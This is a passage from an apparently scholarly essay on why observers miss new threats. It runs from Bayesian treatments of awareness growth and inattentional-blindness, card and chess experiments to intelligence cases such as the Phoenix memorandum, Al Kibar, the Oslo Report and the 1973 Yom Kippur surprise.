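Several philosophers doubt that the old proportions should be preserved. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a problem for the general form of the rule and argues that no plausible restriction repairs it. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that her cases show that a person must first work out how the new possibility changes his list of possibilities, and only then how to carry his beliefs over to the new list.

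A's case shows why the order matters. By "noise" he may have meant any crackle without an obvious source. If so, his noise hypothesis already included long-wave radar, whose probability should come out of noise alone. Taking 0.05 from noise leaves 0.75 and 0.20, which are B's starting figures, and the ratio falls from 4 to 3.75. Both old hypotheses should lose probability in proportion only if long-wave radar is a new rival to both.

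A discovery can also remove old possibilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) extends the theory to allow for this. For instance, the food inspector might find that all her strips came from a contaminated batch, which would rule out every possibility in which the tests had worked.

Schipper questions why a person who has just learned that her picture of the world was incomplete should still trust the relative probabilities in it. He suggests that she holds several candidate sets of beliefs and acts on the one she trusts most. Suppose she has 90% confidence in one set and 10% in another. A new possibility arises, which the first set can accommodate in ten equally good ways and the second in only one. Each version of the first set now gets 9%, while the second set keeps its 10%, so she switches to the second and abandons the first set's relative probabilities.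 This depends on her choosing a single set. If she averaged over all the candidates, the average would keep its old relative probabilities. But people who have to choose one working picture may well behave as Schipper describes.

### Keeping some probability for "something else"

One precaution is to add a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if all the named hypotheses are false. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed this in 1970. John Earman later described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, so that each draws its probability from there and leaves the probabilities of the other named hypotheses unchanged. He worried that later theories would get less and less probability.

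The likelihood is the more serious problem. A third observer, C, assigns a probability of 0.75 to noise, 0.20 to short-wave radar and 0.05 to "something else". To update after the first crackle, C needs to know how probable crackling would be if "something else" were true.

| Chance of crackling under "something else" | Its probability after one crackle |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 |
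| 0.90 | 0.37 |

The words "something else" do not favour one row over another. C can match B's result only by choosing 0.90, and he would have no reason to choose it unless he already had something like long-wave radar in mind. Long-wave radar also predicts a regular pulse from a line of coastal masts, which C could go and check, whereas "something else" predicts nothing in particular and so gives him nothing to check. Reserving some probability for "something else" therefore does little to help anyone recognise a danger until somebody replaces "something else" with a hypothesis that has testable consequences.

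Wenmackers and Romeijn accept most of this. They leave both the prior and the likelihood of the catch-all unknown, so an observer can say only how probable his named hypotheses are relative to one another, not how probable any of them is outright. C could still report that noise is now about 40 times as probable as short-wave radar, but not that it is 98% probable. A commander who heard only the comparison might keep a more open mind than one who heard the percentage.

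In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, Chloé de Canson argues that philosophers have been too quick to call catch-all hypotheses defective. She holds that becoming aware of something always means dividing a possibility one already had into finer ones, which standard Bayesian theory handles well. She means this to cover both the engineer who finds that radar comes in two kinds and someone who has never heard of radar, but it seems to describe the engineer better. Even if she is right that C can rationally hold a probability for "something else", a crackle cannot support that hypothesis until he knows what the something else would sound like.

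### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that such gaps are normal in science. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he points out that scientists often defend a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of the true theory. He examines nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Charles Darwin's, and finds that their inventors repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted the evidence of the time just as well, some of which later scientists accepted. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing some too, particularly in fundamental theory.

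His argument also applies to surveillance, with one important difference. In his cases nobody had thought of the alternative, but when an observer fails to recognise a rival's weapon, the rival has thought of it, and quite often so has somebody on the observer's own side. Martini suspected British radar before the airship flew, and American engineers could tell Lubbock how to pump liquid fuel. An observer may therefore be able to learn the missing hypothesis from someone else, but only if they know whom to ask.

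An observer can at least allow that his list of hypotheses may be incomplete. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning about cause and effect, compares two kinds of decision maker. One abandons her beliefs whenever something inexplicable happens but never suspects that her current beliefs may be incomplete, however often this has happened before. The other estimates how likely she is to meet something inexplicable and how valuable that would be, though she cannot describe what the world would look like afterwards. The second therefore has a reason to look for anomalies. Such an observer might pay for a second flight only because the first returned with an odd noise.

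The rival may also supply the new hypothesis. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers negotiations in which one party decides what to make the other aware of. Expanding one's beliefs to fit what an opponent reveals can be a mistake, because the opponent had reasons for revealing it. In the paper's model, the newly informed party therefore applies reverse Bayesianism only to possibilities she cannot rule out after considering the other side's incentives. Cherwell reasoned similarly when he suspected that the Germans had left their rockets in the open to be photographed. He was right to consider their motive, although his suspicion was mistaken.

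## What experiments show about experts who miss what is in view

Experimenters can test experts and novices on the same material, which the wartime cases seldom allow. They can also change one feature of a problem and see whether the mistake disappears.

*Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes six different reasons why people miss something in plain view. For surveillance, it is usually enough to ask whether the person failed to look, looked without noticing, or noticed something and misinterpreted it. Only misinterpretation is a recognition failure, but several of the best-known experiments are mainly about noticing.

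### Looking without noticing

For *Gorillas in our midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris made 75-second videos of two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in black. Each viewer counted one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the players for five seconds. Some viewers saw an ordinary film, while others saw three recordings laid over one another, which made the figures look transparent. The experimenters also varied which team people watched and how hard the counting was. They tested 228 people, nearly all students, and kept the results of 192, with 12 in each of 16 conditions.

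Overall, 46% of viewers missed the event, compared with 33% of those who watched the ordinary film. When the counting was hard, 55% missed it, compared with 36% when it was easy. In a further test, the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and 6 of 12 viewers missed it.

What people were looking for also mattered. The gorilla was black, and 58% of those watching the team in black noticed it, compared with 27% of those watching the team in white. People who were ignoring black shirts seem to have ignored the black gorilla as well. Simons and Chabris point out that their results do not show whether people noticed the gorilla because it resembled the team they were watching or because it differed from the team they were ignoring.

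These viewers were looking in the right place, since the gorilla crossed the path of the players and the ball. They reported nothing, so by the definitions used for Opana they failed to detect the gorilla rather than mistaking it for something harmless. The German listeners in France in 1940 got further, because they detected Chain Home's pulses and tried to explain them.

Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe repeated the idea with experts in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013). *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, calls it perhaps the best-known study of its kind in radiology. The researchers asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. In the last set they had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report it. Eye-tracking showed that 12 of those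 20 had looked straight at it without noticing it. The other eight may not have looked in quite the right place.

None of the 25 people without medical training saw the gorilla, so the radiologists did slightly better, with four who saw it. If training made no difference, all four successes would fall among the radiologists by chance about one time in twenty. The radiologists were far better at the assigned task, finding 55% of the nodules while the untrained group found 12%. The gorilla was not a medical danger, so failing to report it would harm nobody. The review mentions other studies that used something a radiologist ought to report, such as a large breast mass. It also notes that finding one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice another.

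#### Do they really see nothing?

Most of this research relies on asking people whether they noticed anything unusual and believing them if they say no. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in five online experiments with more than 25,000 people. In the simplest, people judged which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer. On the fourth trial a red line appeared off to one side, and about 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When the researchers told these people about the line and asked which side it had been on, 64% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That would happen if about a quarter of them knew the answer and the rest guessed, although Nartker and colleagues prefer to treat awareness as a matter of degree.

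They also tested people who had been shown no extra object, to measure how readily people say they noticed something. In the largest of these experiments, an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds. Of the people shown the shape, 29% denied noticing anything, while only 7% of those not shown it claimed to have noticed something. People therefore leaned towards saying they had noticed nothing. They may have been unsure of what they saw, or worried that admitting it would suggest they had neglected the counting.

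So part of what looks like a failure to notice may be a failure to report, like the one that nearly occurred at Opana when Lockard saw no reason to phone in the echo. But in the experiment with the coloured shapes, people who denied noticing anything had picked up little information about the shape. They did no better than chance on its location, and their sensitivity to its colour and form was equivalent to an unbiased guesser answering about 52% and 55% of questions correctly. There is also little sign that the gorilla's viewers failed to report what they had noticed. Simons and Chabris asked four increasingly specific questions, ending with whether the viewer had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen, and only one person who hadn't mentioned the event in the first answer reported it in a later one.

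### Rare targets

The gorilla was unexpected, whereas baggage screeners know that a bag may contain a weapon. Their difficulty is that hardly any bags do. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested the effect of this rarity with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later paper on the same problem, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

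*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners. It also reports that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. Targets can be rarer in real screening than in the experiment. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts the incidence of breast cancer in Australia at about 0.115%.

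Bayes' rule explains some of this. An ambiguous shadow might be ten times as likely to appear in a bag with a weapon as in one without. If half of all bags contain a weapon, the odds are ten to one that a bag with this shadow contains one. If only one bag in a hundred does, the odds are about ten to one against. A screener who cleared the bag in the second case would be making a reasonable estimate, but not necessarily a wise decision, because missing a weapon does far more harm than searching a bag unnecessarily.

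Habit and inattention may also explain misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who keep answering "no" can fall into the habit of pressing the button too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

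Rarity can therefore disrupt looking, noticing or interpreting, and a count of misses cannot be used to tell which. Only the screener who sees the shadow and decides it is harmless has failed to recognise something. Even this failure differs from that of the imaginary observer A, because the screener had given the right hypothesis a low probability from the start, while A gave long-wave radar none at all.

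### Giving the usual meaning to something odd

The experiment closest to A's problem is much older. For *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), Bruner and Postman showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Each student saw five cards, of which one to four were trick cards with the colour reversed, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. They showed each card three times for a hundredth of a second, then three times for slightly longer, and so on up to a full second, and stopped once the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

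Students needed to see a normal card for an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise it, and a trick card for 114 milliseconds. They recognised every normal card when it was shown for about a third of a second, but failed to recognise about a tenth of the trick cards even when shown them for a full second.

The students' wrong answers are more informative than the delay. All but one of the 28 students at some point reported a trick card as a normal one, for example by calling the red six of spades an ordinary six of spades or a six of hearts. Some compromised and saw a purple six, or a black six lit by red light. Sixteen became confused at times, including one who said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!" Others kept their first answer. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row, and in six cases a student gave such wrong answers more than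 50 times and never identified the card correctly.

This is a failure to identify something already detected. The students saw a card, often with the right number on it, and gave it the nearest ordinary meaning. Six came close to recognizing the anomaly when they complained that the symbols were upside down. They were right, because they were calling black hearts "spades", and the points of a heart and a spade face opposite ways. Four of the six then worked out what the card was.

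Once students had seen one trick card, they recognised the next much sooner. The threshold for a trick card was 360 thousandths of a second if it was the first card of any kind, 230 after one other trick card, and 84 after two or three. Practice with normal cards did not help. This fits the idea that the students had added trick cards to the possibilities they considered. The exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. Every student had to see a first trick card, and the thresholds for those were so high that the overall average should have been well above 114. Bruner and Postman must have calculated the two sets of averages differently.

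The explanation is also in dispute. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *On the Perception of Incongruity*, lists one attempt to repeat the work, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. Horner and Tung concluded that their findings did not fit the idea that people resist incongruity. The experiment also had no group unfamiliar with playing cards. Such people would not have expected spades to be black, but they would have needed to learn what a spade was before they could name one.

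### When a good idea blocks a better one

Research on chess compares people of different skill. Psychologists use the German word *Einstellung*, roughly "mental set", for the way a familiar solution can stop people finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jugs. After five puzzles that needed the same long method, over 80% of people kept using it on puzzles with a much shorter solution. When he gave them a puzzle that only the short method could solve, 64% failed. In a later comparison, only 5% of people who had not practised the long method failed.

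Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, adapted this for chess. They gave 34 strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked them to find the shortest win, with no time limit. One solution took five moves and used the "smothered mate", a pattern that all young players learn. The other took three moves but was less familiar. Players who missed the three-move solution then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that only that solution worked. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only the second version.

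| Players | Skill above the average rated player (standard deviations) | Found the short win with the familiar mate available | Found it with the familiar mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 5.5 | 100% | not needed |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
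| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

Everyone in the stronger group could find the short win once the familiar mate was gone, so those who had missed it did not lack the knowledge. With the familiar mate available, the stronger group performed about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did without it. That is a large gap in chess, where an average player would normally have no chance against a Candidate Master.

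All the strong players saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. Those who failed to find one typically stopped after eight or nine seconds, about as long as the successful players had needed, although there was no time limit. In eye-tracking experiments, players in such positions said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the one they already had, which may explain why searching helped them so little.

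A second experiment used more ordinary positions and asked another 36 strong players for the best move. On the four harder problems, International Masters and Grand Masters found it 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. On an easier fifth problem, all 36 players found it.

The third experiment was about rejecting an idea too firmly. Twelve chess players who specialized in one line of play first solved a position in which a standard plan was right, then one in which moving a bishop had made the plan wrong. In the last position the bishop was still on its new square, but a knight had moved too, which made the plan work again. Only four players, all Grand Masters, found it. Most of the others had mentioned the right plan and dismissed it. The British radar experts made a similar mistake about the two German dishes, because their technical objection was sound but no longer applied.

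#### Does knowing more make it worse?

Jones thought that expertise could make people worse at understanding a rival's weapon. The chess results support only part of this view. A familiar idea made experts perform below their own best, but more skilled players still did better at every level tested. Bilalić and colleagues also showed the first position, which contained both solutions, to some players weaker than Candidate Masters, and none found the short win. So there was no sign that less knowledgeable players would see what the experts had missed.

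Most experiments in which knowledge puts people at a disadvantage test experts outside their own field. Bilalić and colleagues review several. Bridge experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes to the rules, although they still won more. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on a word-association test when baseball suggested the wrong answers. Waitresses and bartenders were worse than others at judging the water level in a tilted glass, but a more carefully controlled study found the reverse.

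The chess researchers do not consider these fair tests of expertise, because a bridge expert is not an expert in a game with new rules. That objection is reasonable if the question is how experts perform at their own work, but an engineer judging a rival's weapon may well be in the bridge player's position. Germany's radar engineers were experts in radar that used short waves and moving beams, and Britain's radar worked differently. The bridge study therefore seems a better guide to their situation than the chess research, and it suggests that experts can lose part of their advantage over novices without doing worse than them.

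Experts may also underestimate how often other experts miss what is in view. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions of the first chess problem to 12 other strong players and asked how many people at each level would find the shorter one. They predicted that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find it, but only 18% of Masters and no Candidate Masters did. The solution looked easy to players who already knew it, much as the meaning of the echo at Opana looks obvious now.

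### From seconds to months

The card was shown for less than a second and the chess problem took a few minutes, whereas the British argued about German rockets for more than a year. More time usually helps, and most of the students eventually read their trick cards correctly. But the chess players who failed at the first problem had unlimited time and stopped looking because they already had a solution that worked. Observers who think they have explained a signal have the same reason to stop. A chess player may learn that he chose badly when he loses the game, but an analyst who mistakes a radar for a "faulty receiver" may see nothing to correct him for months.

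Agencies can also put more people on a problem, which gives them a better chance of including somebody like Martini, who had already considered the possibility of British radar. Adding people helps less when the task is simply to search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which working in pairs did not help people find more rare targets.

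The experiments on noticing probably apply best to jobs within an agency that involve checking a lot of material quickly. A long investigation may depend on an interpreter who spends a few seconds on each photograph, or on an operator who listens to each frequency for a few minutes. Radiologists and airport screeners do similar work. If the interpreter misses a building, months of discussion will not help, because the people in the discussion will not know about it. If the interpreter does report the building, the experiments with cards and chess are more relevant.

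Neither can show how often such mistakes happen outside the laboratory. Bilalić and colleagues chose positions that contained a tempting second-best move, just as Jones chose stories in which the experts were wrong. Many of the problems an analyst faces may be more like the easy fifth one, which every expert solved.

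## Other explanations: organisation, deception and unwillingness to act

The people in the card and chess experiments had all the evidence in front of them, and nobody wanted them to give a particular answer. For an intelligence analyst, the important file may be in another building, the opponent may have staged what the analyst sees, or leaders may not want the warning. Many writers on surprise attack think these difficulties explain more failures than a lack of the ideas needed to understand the evidence.

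### The Phoenix memorandum

On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote a memorandum to headquarters and the New York office. He had noticed that many people of interest to the FBI were studying aviation in Arizona, and he suspected that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was sending them. He wanted the FBI to contact aviation colleges, obtain visa information on their applicants and ask other intelligence agencies what they knew. Two months later, al-Qaeda hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon.

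The memorandum became a standard example of information that never reached the people who needed it. According to the Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005), the Phoenix office took 17 days to enter it in the FBI's computer system, which notified only the employee assigned to deal with it. None of the supervisors on the address list saw it before the attacks. An analyst in the bin Laden unit took it over, wrote a list of things to check on a sticky note, and did not find time to return to it. The FBI had a separate group for long-term analysis, but the group's only specialist on bin Laden had moved to another unit in July and nobody had replaced her.

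The Inspector General mainly blamed this system. But three people who knew the subject did read the memorandum, and organisational failure alone does not easily explain their reactions. The analyst with the sticky note thought the links to bin Laden were weak. She saw nothing significant in the number of Middle Eastern men at American aviation schools, which were cheaper and better than schools elsewhere. An analyst in another field office also thought it "no big secret" that Arab nationals trained in the United States. An agent on the New York squad that investigated bin Laden considered the theory faulty and would have written back to say so if replying had been his job. All three took the training to be harmless, as it was for the great majority of such students.

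Williams had not foreseen the attacks either. He feared that someone with an aviation degree would get a job in the industry and then hide a bomb on an aircraft or tamper with its machinery. He marked the memorandum "routine" because he knew of no specific plot, and it contained nothing about the men who later carried out the attacks. The memorandum is therefore a poor example of a recognition failure by the working test used for Opana, since even a reader who had thought of suicide pilots would have found little in it to support the idea.

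Zacarias Moussaoui is a better example. In August 2001 he enrolled at a flight school in Minnesota, where he stood out because he knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The local FBI agent suspected a hijacking, and on 24 August a CIA cable described him as a possible "suicide hijacker". That month French officials linked him to Ibn al-Khattab, a rebel commander in Chechnya, and FBI headquarters argued with the Minneapolis office about whether this link justified a warrant to search his laptop. The first suspect in Williams's memorandum was also an aviation student who admired Khattab and had his photograph on the wall. Someone who read both files might have taken each more seriously, although the coincidence is much easier to notice now.

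### Ideas and data in different offices

The best evidence for the organisational explanation concerns two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) describes how the CIA watched them at a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000 and lost them in Bangkok. In March, officials in Bangkok reported by cable that Hazmi had flown on to Los Angeles. Several people in the CIA's bin Laden unit opened the cable, but none acted on it or told the FBI. In June 2001, FBI agents in New York asked why someone had photographed the men in Kuala Lumpur. A CIA analyst in the room knew that Mihdhar had an American visa but kept quiet because he thought he was not authorised to share CIA information.

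In late July an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA began rereading the cables in her free time. She reached the one from March 2000 on 21 August and, according to the 9/11 Commission, immediately understood its significance. The next day, immigration officials told her that Mihdhar had re-entered the country in July. The FBI gave the search for him to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to respond.

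She understood a cable that several people had read without result, but she read it after al-Qaeda had bombed the American warship *Cole* and during a summer full of reports of coming attacks. Her colleagues in March 2000 had less reason to think of an attack inside the United States. Her success therefore does not show that the FBI would have understood the cable in 2000 if the CIA had passed it on.

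Several parts of the government had already thought of a suicide hijacking. In 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed it among the things bin Laden might attempt. They judged it unlikely because it would give him no chance to negotiate the release of prisoners, which they took to be his aim. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped it as too unrealistic and a distraction from preparing for war in Korea. According to the 9/11 Commission, the CIA's Counterterrorist Center never worked out what preparations for such an attack would look like, so nobody was watching for suspicious people learning to fly large jets.

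An agency can therefore have both the right hypothesis and the right evidence and still fail to recognise what the evidence means, because the person reading it hasn't thought of the hypothesis and someone else has. In such a case, poor organisation causes the recognition failure. It is an alternative explanation when the people who lacked the evidence would have understood it. The agents at the New York meeting probably would have, since they asked the right questions about the photographs but got no answers.

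One apparent remedy is to put a single office in charge. The historian Vince Houghton argues that central control under General Leslie Groves helped the Americans assess the German atomic programme correctly, and that they misjudged the Soviet one because they dismantled his system after the war. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb before mid-1951, but the first Soviet test came that August. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Book Review Roundtable*, are not persuaded by Houghton's argument, because the Americans became sure about Germany only after invading it and questioning its scientists, which they could not do in the Soviet Union. Two of the reviewers also blame low expectations of Soviet science and the exclusion of outside scientists from government work. A central office that brings the evidence together can also spread the assumptions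 of whoever runs it.

### Al Kibar

In the early 2000s Syria secretly built a nuclear reactor with North Korean help in the desert near the Euphrates, at a place American officials call Al Kibar. It closely resembled North Korea's plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), officials explained that by 2003 they thought the two countries' dealings were probably nuclear, and that in 2005 they learned roughly where the project was. A search of satellite images then found a large building of unknown purpose.

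The Syrians had added thin walls and a false roof to hide the building's outline, which resembled that of the Yongbyon reactor. The building showed no sign of the electricity supply, ventilation or cooling system that a reactor needs, and it stood in a canyon behind a bank of earth. *The Destruction of Al Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) adds that there were no visible guards and no anti-aircraft missiles nearby. This part of the disguise worked best on observers who knew how states usually protect their reactors, because they would have counted the lack of defences as evidence that the building was not one.

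In spring 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground at the Syrian site, some of them inside the building during construction. Analysts matched the windows, doors and a ventilation duct to satellite images, and the photographs of the reactor vessel confirmed that it was a reactor. According to Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, also had a separate team try to make the case that it was not. Israel bombed the site on 6 September. Syria's president called it "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets*, published 19 years after the bombing, reports that international inspectors have since found that Syria was also hiding a fuel plant and other sites.

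According to the official account, Syria successfully concealed the reactor. The analysts had the right hypothesis for years, but a factory and a disguised reactor are about equally likely to look like a plain square building, so seeing such a building should hardly change the probability of either. Arms Control Wonk (2008) quotes Hayden as claiming that his analysts would soon have identified the reactor without the photographs, because the Syrians laid cooling pipes to the river in spring 2007. That is plausible, but nobody can check it.

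In October 2007 the Taipei Times (2007) reported that a commercial satellite photograph showed the main building well under way in September 2003. It also cited a senior American intelligence official as saying that analysts had looked carefully at the site from its early days but were not sure what it was. At the 2008 briefing, however, officials said that they had found the building only after the 2005 tip, when its exterior was complete. If the earlier account is right, the case may be much closer to a recognition failure, because the analysts could have seen the building before the Syrians disguised it, when it still had the outline of a reactor they knew well.

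### The Oslo Report

Fear of deception can also make an observer dismiss good evidence. Many people in Britain dismissed the Oslo Report for this reason, although the anonymous document of November 1939 gave the first hint of the German rockets. Its author had first written to offer the information, asking the British to accept by opening one evening's German-language news broadcast with the words "Hullo, hier ist London". They did, and the report arrived with an electronic tube for a new kind of fuse. *Scientific Intelligence* lists some of the other contents, including rocket-driven glider bombs and two kinds of German radar.

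The Admiralty thought the report too good to be true. Sceptics knew that the British armed services kept secrets from one another and assumed that German secrets were equally scattered, so they doubted that one man could know so much. But the author, Hans Ferdinand Mayer, directed a research laboratory at Siemens, one of a few large electrical companies that worked for all the German services.

The doubts were reasonable, because a planted report needs some true details to be believable, so confirming a few of them proves little. This report also contained errors, such as a figure for bomber production that was far too high. Jones looked instead at what a deceiver would have gained. In 1940 he reasoned that the Germans might want to convince Britain that German radar was as good as British radar. But he could see no sign that anyone had tried to exploit the report, and the sender had included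 a useful piece of hardware, so he decided to trust it.

His decision proved useful the following winter. The Y Apparatus, a new German bombing aid, used a single radio beam and measured the aircraft's distance along it so that the crew knew when to drop the bombs. The Oslo Report described the method of measuring distance but did not mention beams. Jones guessed that the two were parts of one system, which gave the British several months' warning. According to *Scientific Intelligence*, the Germans found the apparatus jammed on the first night they relied on it to mark targets.

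People who dismissed the Oslo Report understood what it claimed but misjudged its source, which is a different mistake from taking a radar signal for interference. Their mistake also shows a danger in the obvious remedy for Al Kibar, which is to make analysts more suspicious of innocent-looking buildings. This may help them catch the next hidden reactor, but if they become more suspicious of everything, they may dismiss the next Oslo Report. Cherwell's theory that the rockets at Peenemünde were a hoax came from the same kind of general suspicion.

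### Warnings that leaders do not use

The political scientist Richard Betts shifted attention from analysts to the decision-makers they serve. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that decision-makers most often made the worst mistakes in the best-known failures, and that the people who gathered the information seldom did. He also thought that failures were inevitable and that reorganisation could not remove their causes. The evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous, and analysts who report this honestly leave leaders free to choose the interpretation they prefer. Reforms introduced after a disaster weaken as people return to their ordinary work.

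Betts's argument is a useful caution to inquiries that treat a new department as a complete solution. It is less useful for explaining a particular case, because the claim that some failures will always happen does not show which ones could have been avoided. The line between analyst and leader is also less clear than it sounds. Jones thought an intelligence service should be judged by whether it persuaded others to take the correct countermeasures, so he would have blamed the intelligence staff for some of Betts's cases.

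In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl found that general warnings of danger rarely lead to action, and that warnings succeed when they give receptive leaders specific information about a coming attack. He contrasts Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. American codebreakers worked out the target and approximate date of the Japanese attack, and Admiral Nimitz, the commander in the Pacific, trusted them enough to send his aircraft carriers to wait near Midway.

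A comparison by the 9/11 Commission partly supports him. In December 1999 the American agencies that failed in 2001 shared information freely and kept senior officials' attention on terrorism. Jordan had just arrested 16 al-Qaeda members, and a customs officer had caught a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border to attack Los Angeles airport. Everyone was also nervous about computer failures at the new year. In the summer of 2001 the director of the CIA again tried as hard as he could to raise the alarm, but there had been no such arrest and he could not name a target. The agencies' organisation had hardly changed in between, so poor organisation alone cannot explain the difference.

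Dahl's account is hard to treat as an alternative to recognition, however, because a warning usually becomes specific when somebody correctly interprets the details. In August 2001 the American government knew about Moussaoui's flight lessons and Hazmi's ticket to Los Angeles, but their significance was unclear until someone could explain how they were related. Dahl's account works best for what happens after someone has interpreted the details.

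### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur. Most of the Israeli army were reservists, who were at home or at prayer. Mobilising them took about two days, and Israeli military intelligence had long promised to give enough warning to do so.

Israel had ample evidence that Egypt and Syria might attack. Syria had moved its army forward in September, and King Hussein of Jordan had come secretly to warn the prime minister, Golda Meir. Photographs taken on 4 October showed Egyptian forces along the Suez Canal in unprecedented strength, with equipment for crossing it. The Soviet Union, which armed both countries, began flying its advisers' families home. Egypt had announced a large exercise, and the research department of Israeli military intelligence accepted this as the explanation for the Egyptian build-up. In a paper on 5 October, the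 department described the Egyptian preparations in detail, conceded that they looked offensive, and concluded that the probability of war was low.

#### The conception

The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, blamed this conclusion on a fixed idea that it called "the conception". It had two parts:

- Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and suppress the Israeli air force.
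- Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

The conception came from excellent intelligence rather than prejudice. The sources included Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late President Nasser, and for some time the conception correctly described Egyptian policy. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his generals to prepare for a limited war with the weapons they had. They would cross the canal, hold a narrow strip beyond it under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, and pursue their remaining aims through diplomacy. This plan did not require them to defeat the Israeli air force.

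The analysts had therefore considered an Egyptian attack, but had given too little thought to one that Egypt did not expect to win outright. Like observer A with his crackles, they also had a harmless explanation that fitted almost anything. A military exercise involves troop movements, bridging equipment and heavy radio traffic, just as a war does.

An exercise does not explain why the Soviet families left. Suppose an analyst put the chance of an attack at 5% and thought an evacuation twenty times as likely before an attack as at any other time. The evacuation should then have raised his estimate to about 51%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depended on treating the evacuation as an anomaly. The research department noticed the evacuation and had no good explanation for it, but hardly changed its estimate.

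#### The head of military intelligence

Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli political scientist and former intelligence analyst, thinks this account places too little blame on Eli Zeira, the major general in charge of military intelligence, whose conduct he emphasises in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005). Israel had planted special listening devices in Egypt for this kind of emergency. According to Bar-Joseph, Zeira refused to switch them on for most of the crisis and let his superiors believe that they were working and had picked up nothing alarming. On the evening of 5 October, Israeli listeners intercepted a message attributing the Soviet evacuation to an expected attack by Egypt and Syria. Bar-Joseph writes that Zeira held it back overnight.

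Zeira believed that an intelligence chief owed the army's commander a clear estimate. In the spring he had predicted that there would be no war. The army partly mobilised anyway, at considerable expense, and nothing happened. Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski later argued that Zeira and his chief analyst on Egypt had an unusually strong need to settle a question and keep it settled. Zeira came to favour a third explanation, that Marwan had been a double agent who deceived Israel. Bar-Joseph rejects this, and it is hard to reconcile with Marwan's warning to the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, the night before the attack.

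The two accounts are compatible. The conception explains why the research department misread the evidence for weeks, and Zeira's conduct explains why his superiors did not get the chance to disagree. If he alone had been the problem, analysts outside his control should have seen the danger, and a few did. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the southern command, wrote on 1 and 3 October that the exercise was probably a cover for war, but his superior did not pass the papers on. The head of Mossad was also more worried than Zeira. But American intelligence agencies, which did not answer to Zeira, expected no war, though they relied heavily on Israeli judgement.

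Unwillingness to act explains less. When Marwan's warning arrived in the early hours of 6 October, Israel's leaders argued about how many men to call up and rejected a pre-emptive air strike, but they began mobilising that morning. This supports Bar-Joseph's view that they would have acted on better information. But the intercepted message would have given them less than a day's warning, and nobody can know what the listening devices would have picked up.

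### Telling the explanations apart

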